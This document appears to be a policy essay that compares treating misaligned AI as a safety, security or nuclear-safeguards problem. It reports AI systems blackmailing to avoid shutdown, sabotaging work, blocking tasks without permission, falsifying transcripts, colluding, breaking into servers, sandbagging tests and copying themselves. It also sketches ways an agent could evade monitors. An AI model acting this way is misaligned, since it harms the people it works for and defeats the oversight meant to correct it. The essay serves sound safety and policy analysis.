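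OpenAI's problem in early July 2026 was more like the one at Moerdijk. The people leading its response did not understand that the agents had been communicating with one another, so their process model was wrong when testing resumed. This happened at a real company, whereas Carlucci and colleagues had no internal data and have not confirmed that the hazards they list occur in practice.

### What a regulator gains

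If misaligned AI is a safety problem, the developer is clearly the duty-holder, because it chose the training and usually knows most about the model, much as a nuclear plant's operator knows most about the plant. Some laws and codes already take this approach. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks for assessing catastrophic risks, including loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to evaluate and reduce systemic risks.

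Control analysis can make these duties more precise. Carlucci and colleagues studied developers' published frameworks and found a named role with authority to widen a model's deployment but none with authority to narrow it. Someone inside the companies may have that authority, and a regulator could ask who it is.

The classification could also matter in court. Qi and colleagues suggest that under American law a company with no safeguards could be liable for the harm its model does, whereas a company with good safeguards might escape liability if outsiders broke through them. By extension, a developer might try to claim that it was the victim of its own agent if the law treated the agent as an attacker, but it could not do so if the law treated the agent's behaviour as a design fault.

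Safety regulation also offers licensing, which lets a regulator act before harm occurs. A nuclear operator must show that its reactor is safe before it gets permission to run it. In Britain it does this with a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The water company's safety case might claim that low pressure cannot go unnoticed, because the readings reach the engineer through a channel the agent cannot access. The evidence might be drills in which staff lowered the pressure on purpose. A regulator could then challenge a particular step in the argument, which is easier than judging the agent as a whole.

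Safety cases can become a formality. According to Leveson, the report on the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan concluded that the assurance work had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe rather than on finding what might be unsafe. She blames this partly on the high cost of making changes late in development, which puts people under pressure not to find serious problems. An AI developer that has just paid for a long training run would probably feel the same pressure, so regulators have reason to ask for the safety case before training begins as well as before release.

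Another benefit is the habit of investigating accidents to learn from them. Leveson argued in her 2004 paper that investigators looking for someone to blame often stop when they find a suitable person. In 1995 an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot who wanted the radio beacon Rozo typed the letter R into the flight computer. The pilot's chart gave R as the identifier for Rozo, but the computer used it for a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. An investigator could call this pilot error. Leveson lists other explanations for the same events, including the mismatch between chart and computer, poor training and the lack of an international standard, and each calls for a different repair.

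Learning without blame is hard to combine with clear liability, though, because engineers who expect their employer to be sued may say less about what went wrong. An agency would have to protect staff who report mistakes while still holding the company responsible.

### Hazards that conceal themselves

Critics object that safety engineers rely on a hazard being the same whether or not someone is inspecting it, as a corroded pipe is. But Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now regularly recognize when they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower on capability tests when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, the test results in its safety case may be weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

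The usual calculations are also in doubt because they rely on estimates of how often a fault will occur. Qi and colleagues point out that if chance would trigger a fault once in a million times, an attacker may be able to trigger it every time. People who defend against attacks therefore try to reduce the largest loss an adversary could cause, rather than the average loss. An agent that searches for faults resembles an attacker in this respect, even if nobody intended it to search.

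The example of Alice and Bob raises the same difficulty, because an agent that falsifies its own records is like the eavesdropper who computes a new checksum. Some of OpenAI's agents came close to this in July, when they found a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. Lin and colleagues would class such falsification as a safety problem if they went by the developer's intentions, but their example suggests that ordinary safety tools would not detect it.

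Some systems engineers concede part of the objection. Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which traces how small variations in everyday work can combine into an accident. For example, a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation of its code may check only that the code matches the explanation. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate this assumption.

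The engineers have a better reply for STPA. Leveson writes that the method can find both intentional and unintentional causes of loss and "does not distinguish between them". An analyst starts with the loss and works back to its possible causes, which may include deception.

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) describe deception by AI systems in terms of faults that can occur in any control loop. The human controller may have a wrong process model, because the AI system behaved well in testing but pursues other goals when it is unlikely to be caught. The feedback may be false, because the system manipulates it. They also consider a system that refuses a command by pretending that the sender is an impostor. They point out that engineers already use STPA on organisations, whose members can deceive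 one another.

This answers the objection that the method leaves out deception, but it doesn't show that engineers can detect it. Suppose the water company's agent cannot alter the new pressure readings but learns where the gauges are. It keeps the pressure high near them and lets it fall elsewhere, so the engineer is mistaken about the network even though every reading is accurate. STPA would lead the engineer to consider this possibility and perhaps to add more gauges, but it provides no way to determine how many are enough against an agent that looks for the gaps between them.

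Barrett and colleagues acknowledge such limits. Their framework does not address alignment itself, and they left out interactions among several AI agents, which were central to the Hugging Face incident. They consider it an open question whether the framework would work for AI systems at least as capable as people. They suggest that if the analysis showed that nobody could control such a system, designers would at least learn that they should not build it.

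The engineers' reply also weakens the case for calling misaligned AI a safety problem. If STPA works for both accidents and attacks, its usefulness for misaligned AI does not show which of the two misaligned AI resembles. A security specialist could do the same analysis of the water company and recommend the same fixes. The better argument for calling it a safety problem is that the developer made the agent and should answer for what it does, even if the agent hides its actions.

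## The case that misaligned AI is a security problem

A company that deploys an AI agent gives it an account, a password and permission to read or change things outsiders cannot reach. If the agent works against the company, it can do much of the damage a disloyal employee could, and the company has to limit that damage whether or not it learns the cause. People who regard misaligned AI as a security problem therefore call the agent an insider and look for defences in the measures that nuclear plants and intelligence agencies already use against human insiders.

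The security view deals with concealment better than the safety view. Safety engineers have trouble with a hazard that behaves differently during an inspection, but security planners expect this, since a spy also behaves well while the supervisor is watching. Security planners can also leave open whether an AI system has intentions, because a barrier such as a locked door stops people whatever their motive, including those who reach it by mistake.

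### The agent as an insider

*We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, published in January 2025 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, is an early statement of this view. It defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argues that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". Paul Martin, a former head of Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, wrote the paper with Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute.

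Later that year, Martin and Mercer (2025) worked out the comparison in detail in *I'm Sorry Dave*. They describe human insiders by how deliberately they act, whether an outsider directs them, how well they hide, when they turn, what they can access and how skilled they are. They argue that AI systems can be described in the same way. They also thought it unlikely that an AI system would turn hostile merely because its owner was about to retire it. Their October revision, *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (2025), omits that passage and cites a test in which a model facing replacement chose blackmail.

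In June 2026, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues applied the idea to the United States government in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They reduce insider risk to two elements: authorized access, and actions that can damage national security, intentionally or not. AI models already have authorized access. The US military runs them on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has reached more than 1.3 million users. The evidence for damaging actions comes mainly from experiments in which models leaked information, sabotaged work or tried to copy themselves elsewhere.

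Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human staff. The US government's insider threat task force partly supports them, because its definition covers harm that insiders do "wittingly or unwittingly" and so doesn't require malice. But most American rules, like the IAEA's glossary, describe the insider as a person, so existing programmes may miss AI models altogether. Pistillo and colleagues want the government to test models in the settings where they will work, monitor them continuously, and specify which behaviour should lead to a model losing its access.

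"Functionally indistinguishable" is too strong. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a model that misbehaves in an adversarial experiment may not do so when deployed. Similar damage also does not mean that similar defences will work, because a model, unlike a human spy, can be copied a thousand times and retrained.

The broadest version comes from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who advises companies in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) to treat every frontier model as an insider risk. He reasons that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. He does not claim that the models are malicious. He sets aside "the hard problem of alignment" and asks for containment instead: records that the model cannot tamper with, permissions that the company sets itself, and an emergency brake that lets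 an authorized person stop a model mid-task. He repeated the advice in Sydney in November, as Neely (2026) reported in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*.

Nadella's argument covers mistakes and hijacking as well as misalignment, so it supports using security measures on AI agents more than it supports calling misalignment a security problem. A company might fit the same emergency brake to a model it believed was fully aligned.

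### The blackmail experiment and later tests

The best-known evidence that models can act like disloyal insiders is an experiment on "agentic misalignment" that Anthropic published in 2025. Researchers placed 16 leading models in fictional companies, gave them harmless business goals, and let them use company information and send emails. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. In other scenarios, it could leak confidential documents or cancel an emergency call for an executive trapped in a dangerously hot server room.

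Every model misbehaved in some form, according to *Agentic misalignment* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper's account of the study. Either a conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans or the threat of replacement could be enough to cause this. The models behaved properly when the researchers removed both. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone made blackmail rarer but did not end it.

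Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. That figure is a poor guide to how often it would do so in an ordinary office, because the researchers had closed off the ethical ways of reaching the goal. DLA Piper adds that a model may use a detail like the affair simply because the scenario includes it, much as an audience expects a gun shown in the first act to go off by the last.

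These results are now largely out of date for some developers' models. *From 8B to Frontier*, a 2026 retest of 22 models, ran each condition 100 times. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never blackmailed the executive, while the older GPT-4.1 did so in 91% of runs. But DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, blackmailed the executive in 94% of runs, leaked documents in 98% and let the executive die in 100%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro blackmailed the executive in 95%. Some of the improvement may come from models recognizing the test, since Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also never blackmailed the executive, identified the scenario as a test.

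*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as the 2025 study, looks for new failures. In one simulation, a model works as a research agent on an AI project it has objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project in 19 of 20 runs and concealed what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly, but all of them sometimes blocked or altered the work without permission and told the team.

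The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, partly by testing them on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the numbers do not rank the models fairly. A safety engineer might welcome an agent that openly halts a questionable experiment and reports it. But the same act could count as intentional and unauthorized under the IAEA's definition of security, and an employer would probably see it that way if a technician did it.

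Lynch and colleagues also mention a case outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to try to make him reverse the decision. This was coercion, but the agent had no privileged access to the project, so it acted as an outsider.

### Nuclear measures against insiders

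#### Vetting

Before a nuclear plant gives someone access to sensitive areas, it checks who the person is and looks for warning signs, such as a criminal record or large debts. Martin and Mercer find that none of these checks transfers directly to an AI system. The nearest equivalents are tests before deployment, the developer's published description of the model, its reputation, and an examination of its training data.

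In some respects a model is easier to vet than a guard. An examiner can test it in thousands of situations in a day, and the results apply to every copy of the same model in the same set-up, whereas each guard has to be vetted separately.

However, a developer can train a model to pass a test without making it reliable in other situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero after Anthropic trained it on situations much like the test. In unfamiliar situations, it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. An employer would have the same problem with a job applicant who had rehearsed the interview questions.

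A good result in one test also does not guarantee a good result in another. In the 2026 retest, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed anyone but leaked documents in 49% of runs. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that no test before deployment can detect an "agentic insider threat", but this follows from its definition, which covers only agents that pass such tests. Many models have failed pre-deployment tests, so vetting can keep out some bad candidates, though it cannot show that the rest are trustworthy.

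#### Limited access

A well-run nuclear plant gives workers access only to what their jobs require, so a technician who services the turbines has no key to the fuel store. Under the same rule, an AI agent that writes advertisements would have no access to the payroll. This rule carries over to AI agents better than any other nuclear measure because it works the same way whatever the agent's goal is.

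Nadella adds that the controls on access must sit outside the model. He traces this to a 1970s rule of information security, that a program must not be able to bypass or alter whatever enforces its permissions. Nuclear planners rarely have to spell this out because a guard cannot change the lock on a steel door, but an AI agent that can change settings may be able to change its own permissions.

Companies will find the principle hard to apply. Martin and Mercer point out that organisations use AI systems because they can process huge amounts of information, which requires wide access. Access also tends to grow. Employees often keep old permissions when they change roles, and an agent might persuade a manager that it cannot finish its work without new ones. Software barriers also have flaws, as the agents that reached Hugging Face's servers showed.

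#### The two-person rule

Nuclear plants require two authorized people to be present for the most sensitive work, and each must be able to recognize whether the other is doing something wrong, so a thief needs an accomplice. Suppose that one employee in a thousand would steal and that the plant pairs people at random. If each person's honesty is independent of the other's, the chance that both would steal is one in a million.

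Two copies of one AI model are not independent, because they share the same training and therefore the same faults. If each would misbehave with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between them, the probability that both would is

*p*<sup>2</sup> + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at one in a thousand and *ρ* at 0.5, the chance that both copies fail is about one in two thousand, 500 times the chance for two independent people. At a correlation of 1, the second copy adds no protection. In July 2026, one OpenAI agent posted "GO" to another, giving an approval that a second person should have withheld.

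Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different companies check one another, and Nadella also does not want any model to verify its own work. Lynch and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They showed AI models transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance, and asked whether Sonnet had complied. The correct answer was always "no", but when the researchers added that answering "no" would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview answered incorrectly in 85.6% of cases. When they said that answering "yes" would have that effect instead, it answered incorrectly in 16.7% of cases.

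Models from other companies gave the wrong answer in 1% to 14% of cases in the first version. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of mixing companies, because the researchers had chosen transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. Clearer instructions also reduced Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%, mostly because it declined to answer. The rule can therefore carry over if the second party is a person or a sufficiently different model, though models from different companies may still share faults because they learn from much of the same text.

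#### Deterrence

The risk of prison and of losing a career can deter a human insider. An AI system faces neither risk, so *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026), from Google DeepMind, calls for new defences where organisations have relied on deterrence.

The prospect of detection does affect some models. In the retest, GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 91% to 71% when researchers told it that a compliance team would review its actions. But the warning may have worked as a hint to behave well, and a plain instruction not to endanger people reduced the rate to 9%. The warning barely changed DeepSeek V3.2's rate.

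Threats could even make matters worse. Martin and Mercer list decommissioning as the counterpart of disciplinary measures, but in the 2025 experiment the threat of replacement was one of the things that provoked blackmail. DeepSeek Chat, an earlier model in the retest, blackmailed in 24% of runs when shutdown was the only pressure on it. An operator can still remove a faulty agent to end the danger, but it should not expect the removal to deter other agents. Deterrence is still as useful as usual against people, including outsiders who might try to turn an agent against its owner.

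#### Motive

Investigators who suspect an insider usually look for a motive, such as debt, resentment or ideology. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, adapts the "fraud triangle", a theory that people commit fraud when they feel pressure, see an opportunity and can justify the act to themselves. The adapted version replaces pressure with a perceived threat, and justification with the model's reasoning.

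The comparison helps researchers design tests, but it is less useful for predicting what a particular agent will do. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a company founder who was hiding a payment to himself. In some runs, it removed the evidence from the company's files. In another, it helped him at first, then warned his investors after he had told it to stop. A human assistant who did both would seem to have changed sides, but the model did both across runs of the same situation, with no change of loyalty that a supervisor could have noticed beforehand.

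Misaligned AI can still count as a security problem when its motive is uncertain, because insider programmes already cover carelessness. *The Unwitting Accomplice Behind the Modern Insider Threat*, from ISACA, a professional body for information security, reports that espionage and malice do not drive most insider incidents. But security staff use motive to help decide whom to watch, and without it they would have to watch every AI agent.

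### A design basis threat for an AI agent

The design basis threat needs more rewriting than the other nuclear measures because it normally describes people with weapons. A hypothetical case shows what a version for an AI agent might contain.

A nuclear power company uses 50 copies of one AI agent to plan maintenance. The agents read equipment records, write work orders and tell managers which safety tests are overdue. They cannot operate the reactor. The worst outcome the company can foresee is that the agents record a backup cooling pump as tested when nobody has tested it, and the pump then fails when the plant needs it. The government gives the company the following description to plan against.

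| Feature | What the company must assume |
|---|---|
| Number | All 50 copies act together |
| Access | They use everything their accounts allow, and any password they can find in files they can read |
| Skill | They can find unknown flaws in ordinary office software, but cannot move physical objects |
| Knowledge | They know the maintenance rules and how managers check the records |
| Time | They work day and night for nine days before anyone notices |
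| Inside help | One employee approves their requests without reading them |
| Honesty | They behave well in tests and may give false accounts of their actions |
| Aim | They try to have no overdue tests on record, and do not seek to harm anyone |

Several of these assumptions, including the nine days, come from the attack on Hugging Face. The last assumption replaces the motive in a nuclear design basis threat. It specifies the result that the agents' instructions might lead them to pursue too far, so the planners do not have to decide whether the agents want anything.

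Given this description, the company cannot use one copy to check another, or rely on the agents' own reports or the approval of a single busy employee. It could instead have a technician sign a paper form at the pump after each test, and have someone else compare the forms with the database every week. It could also display the pump's running time on a control room meter that isn't connected to the agents' network.

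Testing would resemble the mock attacks at American nuclear plants. Testers would build a copy of the records system, instruct the agents to falsify a pump test, and see whether the staff noticed. An agent told to do this may be more or less persistent than one that does so on its own, so a successful defence would be encouraging but not conclusive.

The state's duty to deal with stronger attackers is harder to apply to AI, because soldiers and police could do little about an agent in a database. The equivalent might be to forbid the plant to use any model whose skills exceed the description. Somebody would also have to revise the description often, because an assumption that suited one model could be badly wrong for another from the same company. In the retest, the blackmail rate was 91% for GPT-4.1 and 1% for GPT-5.4.

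### Whether the agent is an enemy or a defective product

An obvious weakness of the insider comparison is that the organisation under threat may have built the insider. Anthropic investigated why its Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail and found no hidden loyalty. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the behaviour largely to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations and had hardly covered tool use. They think that in a situation the training had not covered, the model reverted to what it had learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about disobedient machines.

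The repair was also more like engineering than counter-espionage, because it retrained the model in a way that no personnel officer could retrain a spy. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of a model declining to misbehave, and its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also explained why the behaviour would be wrong. A much smaller set of conversations in which the model advised people on ethical dilemmas did at least as well. DLA Piper likewise urges companies to manage these models as unpredictable statistical tools and not as minds.

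On this account, the security view wrongly treats a manufacturing defect as an adversary, which could benefit the manufacturer. Nadella tells companies that they remain responsible whatever assurances a model provider gives. The Business Index's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Tells Businesses to Treat AI as an Insider Threat* (2026), a newsletter article, objects that this leaves buyers with the cost and the liability. Microsoft is a large seller of office AI, so the objection deserves attention even if Nadella's advice is sound.

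Defenders of the security view can reply that treating someone as a threat does not excuse the organization that gave them access. A nuclear operator has to protect its plant against its own employees, so it is still responsible when a thief turns out to be one of them. Nadella also asks for prompt disclosure when a system fails, including which controls failed, which would make it harder for a developer to hide a defect.

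Supporters of the security view can add that most organisations that use AI agents did not make them. A hospital that rents an agent cannot retrain it, and if the agent starts copying patients' records, the hospital has to stop it immediately. The hospital can see the agent as an insider, or perhaps a temporary agency worker, while the developer sees a faulty product. Both descriptions can be true of the same agent, and each party can use its own to decide what to do next.

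The reply is convincing for the hospital but less so for the developer. An employer deceived by a spy can say it did not choose the spy's character, but a developer chose the training that shaped the agent. Nuclear security rules require an operator to check its staff, limit their access and watch them, but not to produce loyal people, since nobody knows how to do that. Rules for AI that copied them would require developers to guard against their agents but not to build better ones.

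## The case that misaligned AI is a safeguards problem

Much of what regulators and customers know about an AI agent comes from its developer, which runs most of the tests, keeps the records and has commercial reasons to play down bad news. Australia's government learned only in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had broken into its Medicare portal in June. Nuclear safeguards differ from nuclear safety and security because they are designed for the possibility that the party supplying the information may be hiding something, and because the inspectors' findings go to other governments.

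### How inspectors look for missing plutonium

Safeguards agreements with states that have no nuclear weapons follow a model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), which specialists call INFCIRC/153. It makes accountancy the main tool, with seals and cameras as important supplements. The state divides its nuclear sites into "material balance areas", where staff measure whatever enters and leaves. From time to time they also measure everything inside. The material unaccounted for is

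(starting stock + receipts − shipments) − final stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg. It should have 320 kg left. If staff find 318 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. The cause could be theft, but it could also be measurement error or plutonium stuck inside pipes. The agency therefore has to state the limits of accuracy along with the amount unaccounted for. In a plant that handles two tonnes a year, a measurement error of half a percent is 10 kg.

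How much that matters depends on what a state could do with it. A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount at which inspectors can no longer rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. Bunn, in *International Safeguards*, gives the values as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which needs further processing. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* explains that the figure includes an allowance for material lost in manufacturing, so it is not the least a bomb needs, though people often assume it is.

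The agency also works to deadlines that depend on how quickly a state could turn each material into weapon parts. It aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year.

Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record who comes near it. During a visit, inspectors make their own measurements, often on a random sample. Suppose a store holds 200 cans that should each contain 1 kg of plutonium, and the government has secretly emptied eight. Inspectors who check 40 cans at random have about an 84% chance of finding at least one empty can.

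None of this detects material that the state never declared. In the 1990s, after undeclared material and activities were discovered in some states, the IAEA began checking that declarations were complete as well as correct.

The findings go to the agency's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. Under INFCIRC/153, the Board can report a state to the UN Security Council without proof of diversion if the agency cannot verify that none has occurred. It must first give the state a reasonable chance to reassure the Board.

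### What inspectors of AI would look for

The case for safeguards is clearest when people conceal a problem they know about. Suppose a developer discovers that its best model gives false reports about its own work. Fixing the model would take six months, a foreign rival is three months behind, and the developer's government wants the model for its armed forces. The company and the government both have reasons to keep quiet, and the national safety regulator answers to that government. People in other countries would share the risk without knowing about it. An inspector who works for neither the company nor the government may be the only official with no reason to conceal the problem.

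Safeguards might also apply to an AI system that copies its own weights to a computer outside its developer's control. In nuclear terms, the system would be both the material and the party diverting it. Pistillo and colleagues noted that models have tried to copy themselves in experiments. Strictly, only a state can divert material, but accountancy would show a loss whoever caused it, and removal "for purposes unknown" already counts as diversion, so inspectors would not have to decide whether the system intended anything.

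The Board's power to act when the agency cannot verify is attractive for the same reason. If a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, a regulator might wrongly conclude from good results that it is safe. Under the nuclear rule, inspectors could report that they were unable to tell whether it was safe, and other governments could treat that as a reason for concern.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

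The work of METR, the evaluator that examined the Hugging Face incident, gives some idea of what outside inspection of a developer can achieve. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents METR's pilot assessment of misalignment risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. From August to October, METR then examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Because that inquiry concerned the pace of development, it is better evidence of how inspection works than of whether inspectors could detect a misaligned model.

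METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half people working full time, spent eleven weeks on the work and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave them data on its training methods and computing power, and test scores for unreleased models. An outsider who watched only public releases would not have had any of this information from Anthropic.

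They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main evidence they could publish, a composite of benchmark scores, gave a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of it gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

Access also allowed METR to compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately, much as a nuclear inspector compares a declaration with the plant's own books. The company's public risk report in August put the effect of AI on its research at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of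 the private indicators. The public wording was arguably accurate, but it understated how close the company was to a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public cannot check most of this work. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and describe in general terms what they covered.

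Nuclear inspectors also have to keep some information confidential. INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to protect commercial and industrial information, and the agency can publish even a summary about a state's material only if the Board decides to and the state agrees. But the agency can give the Board specific information, so other governments can see evidence that the public cannot, whereas METR had no such board to report to.

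METR also had no power to make Anthropic cooperate. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the work the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. A state can object to a particular nuclear inspector, but if repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the matter can go to the Board. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized a company's redactions.

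Even the redacted report was useful to outsiders. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from the public version that Anthropic had crossed the threshold its own safety policy sets for dramatically faster progress. She works at METR but had not seen the full report. On 10 November, five days after METR published the report, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

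More access could have given METR more evidence, but Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Inspectors can uncover what a company knows and has not disclosed, but a developer may not know that its model is misaligned.

### Copies leave nothing missing

Accountancy works for plutonium because the same plutonium cannot be in two places. If someone takes 8 kg, the stock falls by 8 kg. When an AI system copies its weights, the original file is unchanged. Inspectors who counted the files every day would still find one model and nothing unaccounted for, even after a copy had left.

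Seals and cameras have closer equivalents in AI. The weights of a large model might fill two terabytes. Copying them out of the building would take about 44 hours over a connection of 100 megabits per second, and half a year if the developer limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second. An inspector could check the limit and read the traffic records, much as a nuclear inspector checks a seal. The limit would work against a thief as well as a disobedient model. But plutonium cannot tamper with its seal, while a model may be able to tamper with the limit. OpenAI's agents took control of the server that stood between them and the internet.

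An equivalent of the significant quantity is harder to find. Four kilograms of plutonium is less worrying than eight, but half a file of weights is useless, and one complete file can be copied any number of times. Misalignment can't be measured as an amount of material either. Kutasov and colleagues greatly reduced a model's misbehaviour by retraining it, and this kind of retraining need not change the size of the file. Test scores are the closest thing to a measurement, but they depend on which situations the testers think of.

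The deadlines would also have to change. Inspectors can allow a month for plutonium because a state needs days or weeks to make a weapon part from it. Someone with suitable computers could probably start running stolen weights within hours. OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, which would have been well within the month allowed for plutonium.

### A true declaration and a dangerous system

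A state with nothing to hide is a harder case for the safeguards view. Suppose a small state has one AI developer and has signed a treaty modelled on INFCIRC/153. The developer has trained a model that maintains software for government departments. During training, the model sometimes lost points because an old password stopped working in the middle of a task, so it learned to leave old passwords active and report that it had removed them. Nobody has noticed, because the developer tests the model on new systems, which have no old passwords.

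Inspectors arrive and check the country's declaration.

| Declaration | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The data centre has 4,000 AI chips | Inspectors count them and read the serial numbers | 4,000 chips |
| The developer trained one large model this year | They compare power use and chip records with the declared run | The records match |
| Sixty copies work in eleven departments | They examine the servers in every department | Sixty copies |
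| The model passed 5,000 safety tests | They repeat 500, chosen at random | It passes all 500 |
| The developer knows of no unintended goal | They interview staff and read internal messages | No sign that anyone knows of one |

The country's declarations are true and complete, so the inspectors correctly report to the other states that all AI in the country remains in its declared use. But 900 old passwords to tax and health records still work. One day a department asks the model for figures that the model has no permission to see, and the model uses one of those passwords to get them.

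If a nuclear declaration is true and complete, inspectors have what they need, because the danger they guard against is a state deciding to divert material. With misaligned AI, neither the state nor the developer has made such a decision. Someone could find the fault by leaving old passwords in a test system and checking afterwards which still worked. Designing that test is a job for a safety engineer, regardless of who employs them.

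Inspectors would do better if an engineer had found the passwords in March and her manager had left the discovery out of the declaration. They might then learn of the discovery from the interviews and messages, and the other states would find out about a danger that the country had hidden.

A treaty could give inspectors the right to run their own tests instead of repeating the developer's. They might then find the passwords in the honest country as well. But their job would then change from checking whether a declaration is true to discovering something the declaring party does not know, and they would need to be at least as good at finding faults as the developer's own staff.

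### Counting the hardware

Supporters of safeguards can reply that inspectors can count the computing hardware that AI systems need instead of measuring misalignment. Chips cannot copy themselves, training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them, and their power supply is hard to hide. In one respect they are easier to account for than plutonium, since each chip can carry a serial number, while plutonium can collect in pipes during processing.

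A significant quantity could then be a number of chips multiplied by a length of time. Suppose that a treaty covers training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, and that a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second. A run of that size would take 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. It would last about 96 days on 30,000 chips and 29 days on 100,000. If inspectors counted chips every 30 days, a government would have to divert at least about 96,000 of them to finish the run before the next count.

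Nuclear rules also offer a precedent for limiting what safeguards cover. Under INFCIRC/153, safeguards do not apply to mines, and a state can ask for an exemption for gram quantities of nuclear material in instruments. An AI treaty could likewise exclude raw silicon and home computers and focus on large clusters.

A hardware count misses progress that comes from better algorithms. Cotra describes a model's capability as depending on training compute multiplied by improvements in algorithms. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a run just under the treaty's limit produces a model that would earlier have needed about twice the limit. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, so an inspector who counted only chips would probably have missed it.

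A chip count also does not show what the chips are doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate their computing power, and the company plans to let evaluators from several organisations monitor such figures. METR would have needed this kind of information for the check that Anthropic dropped. Even with it, an inspector might learn how many chips were running a model but not whether the model was misaligned.

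Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. A system that had copied itself might need only one rented server with eight chips, too few for inspectors to track in practice. Control over large clusters would still limit how many copies could run at once, which matters if the danger comes from 700 agents working together.

Hardware counts are therefore most useful for verifying a promise not to train or run models above a certain size. Inspectors can check such a promise without knowing anything about a model's goals. If states keep the promise, they avoid all systems above that size, both misaligned and harmless.

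However, they would need access to the countries with the most chips. The United States and China are both nuclear-weapon states, where the IAEA applies safeguards under voluntary agreements. NEI Magazine reports that the agency's conclusions for these states cover only material in "selected facilities", and that the agreements allow the states to withdraw that material.

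## The case for a fourth pillar

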